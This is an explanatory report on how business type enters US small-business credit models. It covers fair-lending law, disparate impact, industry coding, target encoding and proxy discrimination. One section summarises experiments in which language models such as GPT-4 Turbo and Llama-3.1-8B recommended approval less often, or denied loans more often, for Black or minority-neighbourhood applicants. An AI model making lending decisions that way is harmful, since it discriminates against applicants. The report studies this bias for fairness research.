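# Business type as an input to credit models: proxy discrimination, disparate impact and the limits of protected-group fairness

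## Fair-lending law and why lenders look at business type

Business type is the variable in a loan application that records the applicant's line of business as a code, a score or a few words of free text. Each category, such as restaurants or trucking, is a sector. Lenders in the United States look at business type when deciding whether to lend to a small firm, because firms in some sectors default far more often than firms in others.

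Business owners of different races, sexes and national origins cluster in different sectors. A lender that is stricter with some sectors may therefore approve these groups at different rates, even when neither its staff nor its software has information on anyone's race or sex. US law on credit discrimination has long addressed such gaps, and research on fair algorithms now does too.

### From application to decision

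A credit-scoring model is a formula that turns facts about an applicant into an estimate of the chance of default, meaning failure to repay. To build one, a lender starts with old loans whose outcome it knows. For each loan it has the facts from the application (the amount, the length of the loan, the age of the firm, credit history, collateral, business type) and a record of what happened afterwards. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best connect the facts to the outcomes. In logistic regression, a standard method, the model adds up the weighted facts x into a score z and converts the score into a probability p between 0 and 1:

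z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each new application, the model computes p, the probability of default, and the lender compares it with a cutoff. The teaching article *Should This Loan be Approved or Denied?* takes business students through the same two stages with real loans. They estimate the probability of default, then class the loan as higher or lower risk. If the cutoff is 10%, an applicant at 9% gets the loan and an applicant at 11% does not. A variable that shifts p by two points can therefore change the decision only for applicants near the cutoff. This is one reason the weight on business type is a poor guide to how many decisions it changes.

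Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains that a model instead predicts a recorded substitute, such as whether a past borrower defaulted within a certain time. Choosing the substitute is a judgement, and a lender who has to justify the model in court has to justify that choice as well. The record also leaves out applicants the lender refused, since they have no loan to repay.

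### Why the line of business matters to a lender

Small firms typically have no public financial statements, as Chen, Lin and colleagues note in *Racial Disparities in Small Business Lending* (2023). Lenders instead consider the industry's prospects, the kind of customers the firm has and what they can find out about the owner. Much of this comes from personal contact and is hard to put in a database, but business type is easy to record. Every applicant has one, and the lender can look up how earlier borrowers in the same sector fared.

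Sectors differ in how steady their revenue is. *Should This Loan be Approved or Denied?* contrasts construction, which expands and contracts sharply over the business cycle, with medical services, where demand is much more stable. Medicine also requires a licence, which the article suggests keeps out people who aren't serious about the venture. Hotel developers tend to overbuild while occupancy is high and then face empty rooms. The success of a new restaurant is very hard to predict, and each new one threatens those already open. The article offers these explanations for students to discuss, so they carry less weight than its data, but they are similar to the reasons a loan officer would give.

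Lenders also look at business type because it affects what collateral a firm can offer. A trucking company owns vehicles that a lender can seize and sell, while a consultancy may own little more than laptops. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) surveyed businesses with 1 to 499 employees and found that, of those with debt, 51% had pledged business assets and 59% had given a personal guarantee. A companion chartbook, the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026), shows that the mix of collateral differs among five industry groups. Collateral limits what the lender loses after a default, and an owner with a building at stake also has more reason to keep paying.

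The most detailed public figures on default rates are for loans backed by the US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees part of a bank's loan to a small firm. The table gives charge-off rates, the share of lending written off, for six sectors in the SBA's 7(a) loan programme.

| Sector | Charge-off rate, loans approved in fiscal years 2020–2023 |
|---|---|
| Dentists' offices | 0.37% |
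| Physicians' offices (except mental health) | 1.17% |
| Full-service restaurants | 2.06% |
| Residential remodelling | 4.47% |
| Long-distance trucking | 4.88% |
| Local freight trucking | 4.99% |

*State of SBA Lending 2026* (Scaramanga, 2026) reports the rates for restaurants, remodelling and long-distance trucking. The other three come from the same independent website, SBA Lender Data, in *Best SBA 7(a) lenders for offices of dentists* and the matching pages for physicians' offices and local freight trucking. The trucking rate at the bottom is more than thirteen times the dentists' rate at the top. Restaurants are in the middle, despite their reputation for risk.

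These numbers will rise with time. SBA Lender Data uses the SBA's records up to 31 December 2025, according to its *Methodology*, and many of the loans still had years to run then. Loans to dentists last about sixteen years on average, compared with under nine for local trucking firms, so the comparison may make dentists look slightly better than they should. Di and Pattison, who studied all 7(a) loans from 2001 to 2017, describe the borrowers as credit-constrained, and a bank's ordinary business customers may show a narrower spread between business types.

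Default rates also varied widely by sector among older loans. *Should This Loan be Approved or Denied?* uses a dataset of 899,164 SBA loans from 1987 to 2014. Default rates ran from 8–10% in broad sectors such as mining, agriculture and health care to 28–29% in finance and in real estate. (These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because the dataset includes only loans that had already ended, in repayment or in default.) The age of the firm made far less difference than its sector, with default rates of 18.98% for new firms and 17.36% for established ones.

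An SBA audit report (2019) identified five high-volume retail industries with default rates of at least 40% among loans from 2002 to 2009. Loans to those industries produced 4,415 defaults and about $150 million in charge-offs. The agency had tracked approval volumes and loss rates and had assessed risk lender by lender, but it had no programme that would have detected this pattern by industry. The case therefore offers no precedent for safely ignoring business type.

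The rates above are raw averages, so they don't show how much business type adds to a model that already has other information. Dentists borrow $910,000 on average and local trucking firms $271,000, and their loans run for very different terms. In the 1987–2014 data, loans of twenty years or more, which the article treats as backed by real estate, defaulted 1.64% of the time, compared with 21.16% for shorter loans. Some of the apparent difference between sectors could therefore come from differences in the loans, and business type may add less to a model that already includes term and collateral than the table suggests.

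Differences within a sector can also be larger than differences between sectors. In local freight trucking, the charge-off rate was 1.92% at Huntington National Bank and 19.92% at TD Bank, though both made small loans, averaging under $90,000. Di and Pattison find that lenders' loans perform better in industries they specialise in, plausibly because knowing a trade helps a lender tell strong firms from weak ones within it, which an average for the whole trade cannot do.

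Sector risk also changes over time. Equifax's *Small Business Lending Decreased in March 2026* (2026) reports that the credit bureau's default index rose over the previous year in eight of 17 industries, including by 26% in educational services, 16% in mining, oil and gas, and 13% in agriculture. Equifax's *Main Street Lending Report* (2026) puts the national index at 3.27% in May 2026, slightly below its level a year earlier. Mining and agriculture were among the safest sectors in the 1987–2014 loans, so a model trained on those loans could now underestimate the risk in both sectors.

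### What the law forbids

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, after hearings at which witnesses described, among other things, lenders who required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. The Act forbids a lender to discriminate on the basis of:

- race or colour
- religion
- national origin
- sex or marital status
- age
- receipt of public assistance
- the exercise of rights under the federal Consumer Credit Protection Act

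These are the protected characteristics. The Act covers business credit as well as consumer credit, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, mentions in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes Regulation B, the set of rules that implements the Act.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. A loan officer commits it by demanding more collateral from a Mexican-born restaurant owner than from an otherwise identical owner born in Ohio. A lender also commits it by adopting a neutral-looking rule as a proxy, or stand-in, for a protected characteristic in order to keep a group out.

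Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. It occurs when a neutral rule, applied to everyone alike, produces unequal results for a protected group and lacks an adequate justification. The idea comes from employment law, especially *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not screen workers with requirements that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no demonstrated connection to the job. Regulation B extended the idea to credit in 1977 as the "effects test". The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. It had made no such ruling on ECOA when Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022, but they report that federal courts had consistently allowed the claims since the 1980s. US federal agencies stopped applying disparate impact to credit in 2025 and 2026, first under an executive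 order and then through a rewritten Regulation B, though some states' laws and most of the research still rely on it.

### How a disparate-impact case runs

A case of this kind passes the burden of proof back and forth between the two sides. With business type as the disputed practice, it would go like this:

1. The borrower identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity. Pointing to unequal approvals across the lender's whole business is not enough. The borrower has to name something, say the model's penalty for trucking firms, and show with statistics that this penalty falls disproportionately on a protected group.
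2. The lender justifies the practice. This defence goes by the name of business necessity, and in credit it usually amounts to showing that the practice helps to predict who will repay. Figures like those in the table are the obvious evidence.
3. The borrower offers a less discriminatory alternative: another rule or model that would serve the lender's need with a smaller disparity, and that the lender refused to use. A model that replaced the sector with the firm's own cash flow might qualify, if it predicted default about as well.

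The old official commentary on Regulation B combined the last two steps. It allowed a practice that met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. The words "as well" are important because a lender can argue that a less accurate alternative doesn't meet its need as well.

In practice these arguments have favoured lenders. Kumar and colleagues found no successful disparate-impact challenge to credit scores, which they attribute partly to official guidance that defined business necessity fairly broadly. They also thought lenders could credibly argue that scores had expanded credit to minority applicants compared with other methods. It is less clear whether sector deserves the same leniency, because a sector's default rate summarises what other people in the trade have done rather than the applicant's own record, as a credit score does.

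### The adverse impact ratio

The usual measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. Suppose a lender approves 80% of dental practices and 40% of trucking firms, regardless of who owns them. Of 100 applicants from the protected group, 75 run trucking firms and 25 run dental practices. Of 100 applicants from the comparison group, 25 run trucking firms and 75 run dental practices.

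Approval rates: (75 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.80) / 100 = 50% and (25 × 0.40 + 75 × 0.80) / 100 = 70%

Adverse impact ratio: 50% / 70% = 0.71

A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. Under the "80% rule" that employment lawyers often cite, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, and this lender's ratio is below that. Kumar and colleagues caution that the Supreme Court has never said which statistic to use under ECOA. The ratio can also be hard to calculate, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Anyone calculating it may therefore have to estimate which applicants belong to each group, as the CFPB has done for race using surnames and addresses.

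The larger difficulty is deciding which applicants to compare. Courts generally expect a plaintiff to compare qualified applicants, and agencies have preferred statistics that hold the legitimate drivers of creditworthiness constant. In the example, the ratio is 0.71 without controlling for business type. Controlling for it removes the disparity, because truckers in both groups have a 40% chance and dentists in both groups have an 80% chance. Choosing between these results requires first deciding whether being a dentist is part of being a qualified borrower, which is the point in dispute.

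The same calculation can compare sectors. Trucking firms have half the approval rate of dental practices, and that ratio of 0.50 is worse than the protected group's. ECOA gives a trucker no claim on that ground, because business type is not a protected characteristic. Nearly all the law and research on fair credit compares legally protected groups. The rest of this report is about how much of it can guide a lender, a regulator or a refused applicant when the line of business is the reason for the refusal and, in some cases, the only thing the refused applicants have in common.

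## How business type enters a credit model

Owners describe their business in words on a loan application, but a credit-scoring model uses numbers. Suppose an owner writes that the firm mainly repairs furniture but also sells some. The lender, or a data company it pays, assigns the firm to a sector, then converts the sector into one or more numbers that the model uses alongside the firm's age, collateral and credit history. A mistake in either step can lead the lender to reject the application.

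### Assigning the sector

The standard label for business type is a code from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which US statistical agencies use. The code has up to six digits, and each extra digit narrows the category. Furniture repair is 811420. The 81 stands for "other services" and the 811 for repair and maintenance, so a furniture repairer shares its first three digits with a transmission shop (811113). *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* (Dong and Quan, 2025) lists 20 categories at two digits, 308 at four and 1,012 at six.

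The simplest way to get a code is to ask the owner. Tax returns give an idea of how often owners give the wrong one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, asks businesses for their NAICS code, but a wrong answer has no tax consequences. *NAICS Code Prediction Using Supervised Methods* (2022), by the IRS researchers Oehlert, Schulz and Parker, compared the codes that owners reported with codes that the agency had checked. In the 2016 sample, 22.0% of sole proprietors (sole owners of unincorporated businesses) had reported the wrong sector or no usable code. The figure for corporations was 16.5% in 2015. These figures cover only the first two digits, so errors in the full code are probably more common.

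Some trades are harder to classify than others. Oehlert and colleagues found that 96% of the sole proprietors who reported transportation belonged in that category, compared with 75% of those who reported "other services", which includes furniture repair. No single code is right for some businesses. Dong and Quan give the example of a brewery that makes beer, sells bottles to the public and runs a bar, and so fits manufacturing, retail and food service.

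Businesses that take card payments also have a merchant category code, which the payments industry uses to record what they sell. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) notes that a high-risk merchant may claim a lower-risk category to avoid high processing fees. A loan applicant who knows that lenders are wary of a sector has a similar incentive.

Card transactions can reveal a false merchant category, because different kinds of merchant have different patterns of sales. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) tested this by randomly changing the category of 10% of the merchants in its test data. Its model detected 81% of the changed categories, and 80% of the categories it flagged had been changed. Deliberate lies are probably harder to detect than random changes, because a merchant can choose a category similar to its true one.

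Software can also assign a code from text. *Implementing Interactive Classification Tools in the 2022 Economic Census* (Wiley and Whitehead, 2022) describes BEACON, a US Census Bureau tool that suggests codes while a business fills in a form. BEACON removes common words, corrects misspellings and reduces the remaining words to their stems. It has a record, drawn from millions of past descriptions, of how often each word goes with each code. It gives "tutor" more weight than "retail" because "tutor" is strongly associated with one code, while "retail" appears under many. BEACON then scores the two-digit sectors, followed by the six-digit industries, and shows the respondent a ranked list. In a 2021 field test with about 37,000 establishments, BEACON returned the correct code 90% of the time, and respondents selected it 83% of the time.

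A lender that accepts BEACON's top suggestion without asking the owner should expect more errors. Dong and Quan report that the top suggestion for a six-digit code is right only 41.5% of the time. Other tools use different data. In *Using Public Data to Generate Industrial Classification Codes* (2019), Cuffe, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used website text and Google reviews for about 120,000 employers. Dong and Quan added labels from online directories and tried an openly available language model without training it for the task. Oehlert and colleagues used figures and short descriptions from tax returns to fill in missing codes.

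| Tool | Material | Correct first guess, two digits | Correct first guess, six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Owner's description | — | 41.5% |
| Oehlert and colleagues | Sole proprietors' tax returns without a usable code | 65.7% | — |
| Cuffe and colleagues | Websites and reviews | 59% | — |
| Dong and Quan, main method | Websites, reviews and directory labels | 52.5% | 20.7% |
| Dong and Quan, open language model | Text about the business | 23.1% | 3.5% |

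The rows cover different firms, so small differences between them mean little. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that CodIA, a tool for Spanish official statistics, performed similarly, giving the right code 63% of the time when it had to give only one.

Stronger language models are probably more accurate than the open model in the table. *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System* (2026) reports that 97% of the sector labels OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave to software projects were correct, though the share was only 73% in manufacturing and in wholesale trade. Software projects are not firms, so the result may not carry over to loan applications.

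Replacing the owner's answer with a model's prediction can also introduce errors. When Oehlert and colleagues applied their model to sole proprietors who had reported a valid code, it corrected 1,778 wrong sectors but made 1,358 correct ones wrong. They recommend keeping the owner's answer for this group and using the model to flag doubtful cases.

Nobody appears to have tested whether coding errors vary with the owner's race, sex or national origin. Oehlert and colleagues break errors down only by tax form and sector. They report that the accuracy of Cuffe and colleagues' method ranged from 5% in sectors with little data to 83% in sectors with a lot. A tool trained on past descriptions may do worse with owners who write in a second language, and a tool that uses reviews has little data on firms with no online presence. Credit models could therefore apply another sector's default rate to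 owners in some groups more often than to others.

### Turning the sector into a number

The most transparent method gives each sector its own column, which holds a 1 if the applicant belongs to that sector and a 0 if not. Logistic regression then learns one weight per column. If the weight for trucking is 0.5 relative to a reference sector, being a trucker adds 0.5 to the score z, which multiplies the odds of default by e^0.5, or about 1.65. For an applicant whose probability of default would otherwise be 8%, this raises it to 12.5%, and a lender with a 10% cutoff refuses the loan.

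*Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (2021) points out that this method needs a column for every category. For six-digit industry codes, that means about a thousand columns, many with hardly any loans.

A decision tree divides past loans by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts from the default rate in each final group. One question might separate trucking and remodelling from all other businesses. If the tree uses business type only for firms less than two years old, business type affects the predictions for those firms but not for older ones. Many credit models add up the results of hundreds of trees, so they have no single weight for trucking.

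A third approach represents each sector as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar businesses get similar lists. Dong and Quan worked with 13,287 business labels from websites. An earlier version of the system had converted the labels to embeddings and sorted them into 24 clusters. It put one-star and five-star hotels in the same cluster but separated "AC Repair & Service" from "A/C Repair & Replacement". Dong and Quan replaced the clusters with 24 numbers from a newer language model. This reduced a standard measure of error in predicted insurance claims by only 0.7% on new data, and none of the 24 numbers ranked among the model's 25 most important inputs. The small gain doesn't show that business type is unimportant, because some of the model's 537 other inputs also described the industry.

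### Target encoding

Target encoding replaces the name of a sector with the default rate of its past borrowers. All the sectors then fit in one column. The weakness is that a small sector's rate can be mostly luck. In the extreme case of a sector with one past loan, the encoded value is simply that loan's outcome, 0% or 100%, as *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (2022) explains. Lenders can reduce the problem by pulling each sector's rate towards the overall rate:

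encoded value = (n × sector default rate + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of past loans in the sector, and m controls how strongly the sector's estimated default rate is pulled toward the overall rate. The effect is the same as adding m imaginary loans to the sector that default at the overall rate.

In an example where the overall default rate is 5% and m is 100, two sectors each have a default rate of 15%. One had 3 defaults in 20 past loans, and the other had 300 in 2,000.

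20 loans: (20 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.05) / (20 + 100) = 8 / 120 = 6.7%

2,000 loans: (2,000 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.05) / (2,000 + 100) = 305 / 2,100 = 14.5%

The encoding moves the small sector, with 3 defaults in 20 loans, close to the overall default rate, but leaves the large sector, with 300 in 2,000, near its own rate of 15%. This difference is justified because chance has more effect on small samples. A sector whose true default rate is 5% would produce three or more defaults in 20 loans about 8% of the time, so among several hundred such sectors, dozens would look this bad by chance. At the same true rate, chance could not plausibly produce 300 defaults in 2,000 loans. However, if the small sector really is as risky as its record suggests, the encoding makes its applicants look safer than they are.

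The choice of m matters most for small sectors:

| m | Sector with 20 loans | Sector with 2,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 11.7% |

*When is simple target encoding optimal?* (2026) recommends estimating m from the data instead of fixing it in advance. If sectors' default rates differ by much more than chance would produce, the estimate of m is low and each sector's encoded value stays closer to its own default rate. For a sector absent from the training data, n is 0 and the formula returns the overall rate. The paper suggests instead using the average outcome among categories that appear only once in the data, because rare categories may differ from common ones.

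Another danger is that a loan's own outcome helps set its encoded value. The model then seems to predict well on old loans, because the input partly reveals the outcome, but does badly on new ones. To prevent this, the lender can calculate each loan's value from other loans only. Errors in very small categories are easy to miss because they barely affect a model's overall accuracy, but according to *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, they can still change measures of fairness.

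The encoded value is one more input x in the formula, with its own learned weight, and not the applicant's predicted probability of default. The model can therefore correct for some of the differences between sectors in loan length and collateral.

### Broad codes and thin data

Broad industry codes assign the same code to different kinds of businesses. Dentists and physicians share the two-digit code for health care, although their charge-off rates on SBA loans differ. Furniture repairers share a two-digit code with car mechanics.

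Finer codes separate these trades but leave fewer loans in each. A lender with 20,000 past loans would have about 20 per category if they were spread evenly over the six-digit codes, as in the small-sample case above. Automated coding also gets worse with finer categories, as the fall from 52.5% to 20.7% in Dong and Quan's results shows. A lender therefore can't fix the problem with broad codes just by using all six digits.

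Coding errors also distort a trade's recorded default rate. Suppose firms in a trade default 15% of the time, but a quarter of the firms with its code belong elsewhere and default 5% of the time. The recorded rate is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 12.5%, which understates the risk of the firms that belong in the trade and is two and a half times the actual rate for the misfiled firms.

### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

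*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that accepted applicants differ from applicants in general. A sector's default record can therefore be misleading, because it leaves out the applicants who were rejected. Suppose 100 restaurants apply for loans, and 40 are strong, with a 3% default rate, while 60 are weak, with a 12% default rate. The true rate for the whole group is 8.4%. If loan officers distrust restaurants and approve only the strong ones, the recorded rate is 3%, and a model trained on that record may underestimate the risk of lending to restaurants. The model can correct for this if the data include whatever made the strong restaurants strong, such as a good credit score, but not if the officers relied on impressions that nobody recorded.

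Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) does this by scoring refused applicants with a simple model and keeping only those with the most extreme scores. It labels these as likely payers or likely defaulters, with more defaulters than payers, and adds them to the training data. It uses logistic regression for the labelling because a decision tree can't extrapolate beyond the values found among accepted applicants.

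Extrapolation is of limited use for business type. A logistic model can extend a trend in firm age to firms younger than any the lender has approved, but it cannot learn a weight for a sector in which the lender has never approved a firm, because it has no repayment outcomes for that sector. The most convincing way to check a model's predictions for applicants the lender would normally refuse is to lend to some of them, record whether they repay, and accept the losses.

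A written list of industries that a lender won't finance makes this gap permanent, because no loans in those industries ever enter the data. A trucking firm's strong cash flow can outweigh a model's learned penalty for trucking, but the lender refuses a firm in a listed industry whatever else is in its application. The list is at least easy to find and dispute, whereas a penalty spread across hundreds of decision trees may be hard for even the lender to describe.

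### Language models that read the description

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read the owner's description directly, without the coding step. Some research already uses written accounts of businesses as data. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025), for example, uses the assessments loan officers write after visiting borrowers, along with versions that ChatGPT has refined.

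If a lender asks a language model for a decision, the penalty for a sector comes largely from the model's training text rather than the lender's own loans. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) suggests how such a model might rank sectors. Perplexity's Sonar model put utilities, grocery stores and schools in its lowest risk level for merchants, and hardware stores, florists and spas in the second lowest. Its reasons concerned fraud and disputed card payments, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether a florist would repay a loan.

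Several experiments have tested language models on lending decisions by changing one detail of an application and keeping the rest fixed. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications. Its baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gap was 13.3 points. A gap also appeared when only a name or city hinted at race. Instructing the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also varies race in simulated decisions about approval and interest rates.

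Such instructions were less reliable in *Hidden in the Reasons*, a study of four small, open models by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026). They gave the models two versions of 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with a large minority population. The second version replaced the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share with those of a nearby, mostly White area with a similar income. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the original, majority-Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% with the mostly White one. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in denials, but when it denied both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them.

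*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found better results for newer and larger models. It tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. An applicant's position in a list mattered about as much as any effect of the name. However, the study was too small to exclude a modest penalty when models ranked loan applicants, and names are a weaker signal than a stated race or a neighbourhood's minority share. The test may therefore partly explain the better results.

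None of these experiments varies the applicant's line of business, and no published experiment appears to have isolated its effect on business loan decisions. Any gap in approvals between applications that differ only in race is unwarranted, but a gap between a trucking firm and a dental practice may be justified, so researchers would have to compare it with the two sectors' repayment records. To detect a penalty too small to change the decision, they could also compare the model's internal scores for "approve" and "deny", as *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does for race.

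A simpler test would change the description of a business but keep its type the same. A language model that reads the description can distinguish "nail salon" from "Vietnamese nail salon", which a model that receives only the NAICS code can't do because both have the same code.

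## How business type can stand in for race, sex or national origin

### Who owns which businesses

The Annual Business Survey collects data on the owners of US businesses with paid employees. There were about 5.9 million of these firms in 2023. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that White owners had 80.6% of them, Asian owners 11.5%, Hispanic owners 8.4% and Black owners 3.4%. Hispanic owners can be of any race, so the shares overlap. Women owned 22.9%.

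Business owners tend to work in different sectors depending on their race, ethnicity and sex. In 2022, 25.6% of Black-owned employer firms were in health care and social assistance, and 22.2% of Asian-owned firms were in accommodation and food services, according to the Census Bureau (2024). Construction was the largest sector for Hispanic owners in 2017, with 15.6% of their firms, according to MBE Magazine's *Annual Business Survey Release Provides Data on Minority- and Women-Owned Businesses*. A chart in the Census Bureau's *Women-Owned Employer Businesses in the United States* (2025) shows about a third of women-owned firms in either health care or professional, scientific and technical services, and only about 5% in construction.

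The same survey shows what share of each industry a group owns. The table uses 2023 figures from *Black employers are reaching new heights*, an analysis by the US think tank Brookings. The last column divides each share by 3.4%, the Black-owned share of all employer firms.

| Industry | Black-owned share | Compared with all employer firms |
|---|---|---|
| Transit and ground passenger transportation | 13.7% | 4.0 times |
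| Health care and social assistance | 7.7% | 2.3 times |
| All employer firms | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| Fabricated metal manufacturing | 0.4% | 0.1 times |
| Machinery manufacturing | 0.3% | 0.1 times |

Business type can produce a large disparity between groups while revealing little about any one applicant's race. Black employers are more than twice as likely as employers in general to run a health care firm, so a lender that was strict with health care firms would refuse Black employers disproportionately. But more than 92% of health care firms have owners who aren't Black, so the sector is a poor way to guess an owner's race.

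These figures don't show which groups a model would favour. Health care had one of the lowest default rates among SBA loans from 1987 to 2014, so a model that rewards the sector could help Black and female owners. Finer industry codes might reduce that advantage. Dentists have an especially good repayment record, and Brookings notes that only 3.8% of them are Black. A model that uses six-digit codes gives the benefit of that record to dentists alone, instead of spreading it across all of health care as a two-digit code does.

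The mix of owners also differs among the 30.4 million businesses without employees. According to the Census Bureau, women own 42.3% of them, and Black owners have 14.4%, about four times their share of employer firms. A lender that makes small loans to self-employed people can't assume the figures for employers describe its applicants. None of these figures cover national origin, and Asian or Hispanic ethnicity is only a rough guide to it.

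### Why a sector's default rate may be high

Suppose a group of owners clusters in a sector with a high default rate. The lender's records show the same rate whatever its cause. But the cause affects whether the lender could do without business type in its model, and whether it is fair to penalize owners for being in that sector.

One possibility is that the trade itself is risky. A builder loses orders in a recession no matter who owns the firm. Even a careful owner with ample savings would be more likely to default after moving from accounting into construction. Business type would then provide information missing from even a very detailed file on the owner.

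Another possibility is that the sector stands in for something the lender hasn't measured, such as cash reserves. A trade that is cheap to enter may attract owners with little money, and a firm with two weeks' cash can fail because one customer pays late. The work itself may be no riskier than any other, but a model without data on reserves will penalise everyone in the trade, including owners with plenty of cash. Adding reserves to the model should shrink that penalty.

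A high default rate can also result from unequal access to credit in the past. Brookings reports that lenders reject Black women who own businesses at three times the rate of white owners, and that 61% of these women fund their businesses themselves. Owners who start with too little capital, or who can get only expensive loans, are more likely to miss payments.

For example, suppose lenders used to charge Mexican-born owners more for the same loan, and the higher payments raised their default rate from 5% to 10% in every sector. Mexican-born owners took 40% of the loans in one sector and 10% in another. The recorded default rates would be:

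0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 10% = 7.0%

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% = 5.5%

A model trained on these loans would treat the 7.0% sector as riskier, although the businesses in the two sectors are equally sound. The old overcharging would count against every owner in that sector, including those born in the United States. In this case the lender could correct the error by adding the interest rate on each old loan to the model. If another bank's refusal had left owners with too little capital at the start, the lender would have more trouble correcting for it, because its files probably don't mention the refusal.

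Unequal treatment can also make a sector look safer, because a lender that approves only a group's strongest applicants records few defaults among them. A sector's default rate therefore can't show by itself whether there was past discrimination.

Several of these causes can affect the same sector. Restaurants have unpredictable sales, and many of their owners may also have small reserves. A single default rate for restaurants combines the two effects, and a lender can't separate them without more data.

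### Prince and Schwarcz's definition

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it falls more heavily on a protected group. Many people use "proxy" more broadly, for any variable that correlates with race.

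They illustrate this with a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts insurance claims. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably not improve the insurer's predictions if the insurer already knew each applicant's genetic risk.

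The higher price also falls disproportionately on Black applicants. But if other variables, such as income and access to health care, explain any racial differences in life expectancy, membership would predict claims just as well even if the insurer knew everyone's race. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, even though its pricing has a disparate impact by race.

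Business type can act as a proxy in the same way. In the example of the overcharged owners, the two sectors have default rates of 7.0% and 5.5%, but both have a rate of 10% among Mexican-born owners and 5% among all other owners. Sector predicts default only because it is correlated with national origin, so penalising it is proxy discrimination, even if nobody at the lender intended or knew about it. By contrast, if building firms default more often than accountants among both men and women, the penalty for builders may have a disparate impact by sex, but the link between sector and default doesn't depend on the owner's sex.

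When a credit model lacks data on cash reserves, business type may stand in for reserves alone or partly for race. If owners in a sector have similar reserves whatever their race, the sector stands in only for reserves. If Black owners have thinner reserves than white owners in every sector, perhaps because they inherited less, race itself predicts default, and the model may favour or penalise a sector partly because of its owners' race.

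Prince and Schwarcz distinguish cases by why the protected characteristic predicts the outcome:

- In *causal* proxy discrimination, the characteristic itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease produces the illness.
- In *opaque* proxy discrimination, it predicts the outcome through something that nobody can yet measure well. Their example is sex and car insurance: young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure.
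- In *indirect* proxy discrimination, it predicts the outcome through something measurable that the model happens to lack. An employer that needs tall workers but has no data on height might favour men, or a model might favour people whose Netflix viewing suggests that they are men.

A lender that couldn't find out applicants' reserves would be in the opaque category. If bank-account data became available and the lender didn't use them, it would move to the indirect category. Prince and Schwarcz expect indirect proxy discrimination to decline as firms collect more data, but they are more pessimistic about the other two kinds. They argue that removing the obvious proxies doesn't help much, because software that searches for patterns will find less obvious ones. If a lender deletes business type, its model may put more weight on collateral or loan length, which also differ between trades.

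In redlining, banks refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers. Using location as a deliberate proxy for race in this way is disparate treatment. Unintentional proxy discrimination normally leads to a disparate-impact claim.

### Having the capacity to be a proxy and being used as one

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a variable's *capacity* as a proxy from its *use* as one. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about capacity, meaning how accurately someone could work out race from the ZIP code. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is also a claim about use, meaning whether the ZIP code affects the model's predictions, which it may not do even if its capacity is high.

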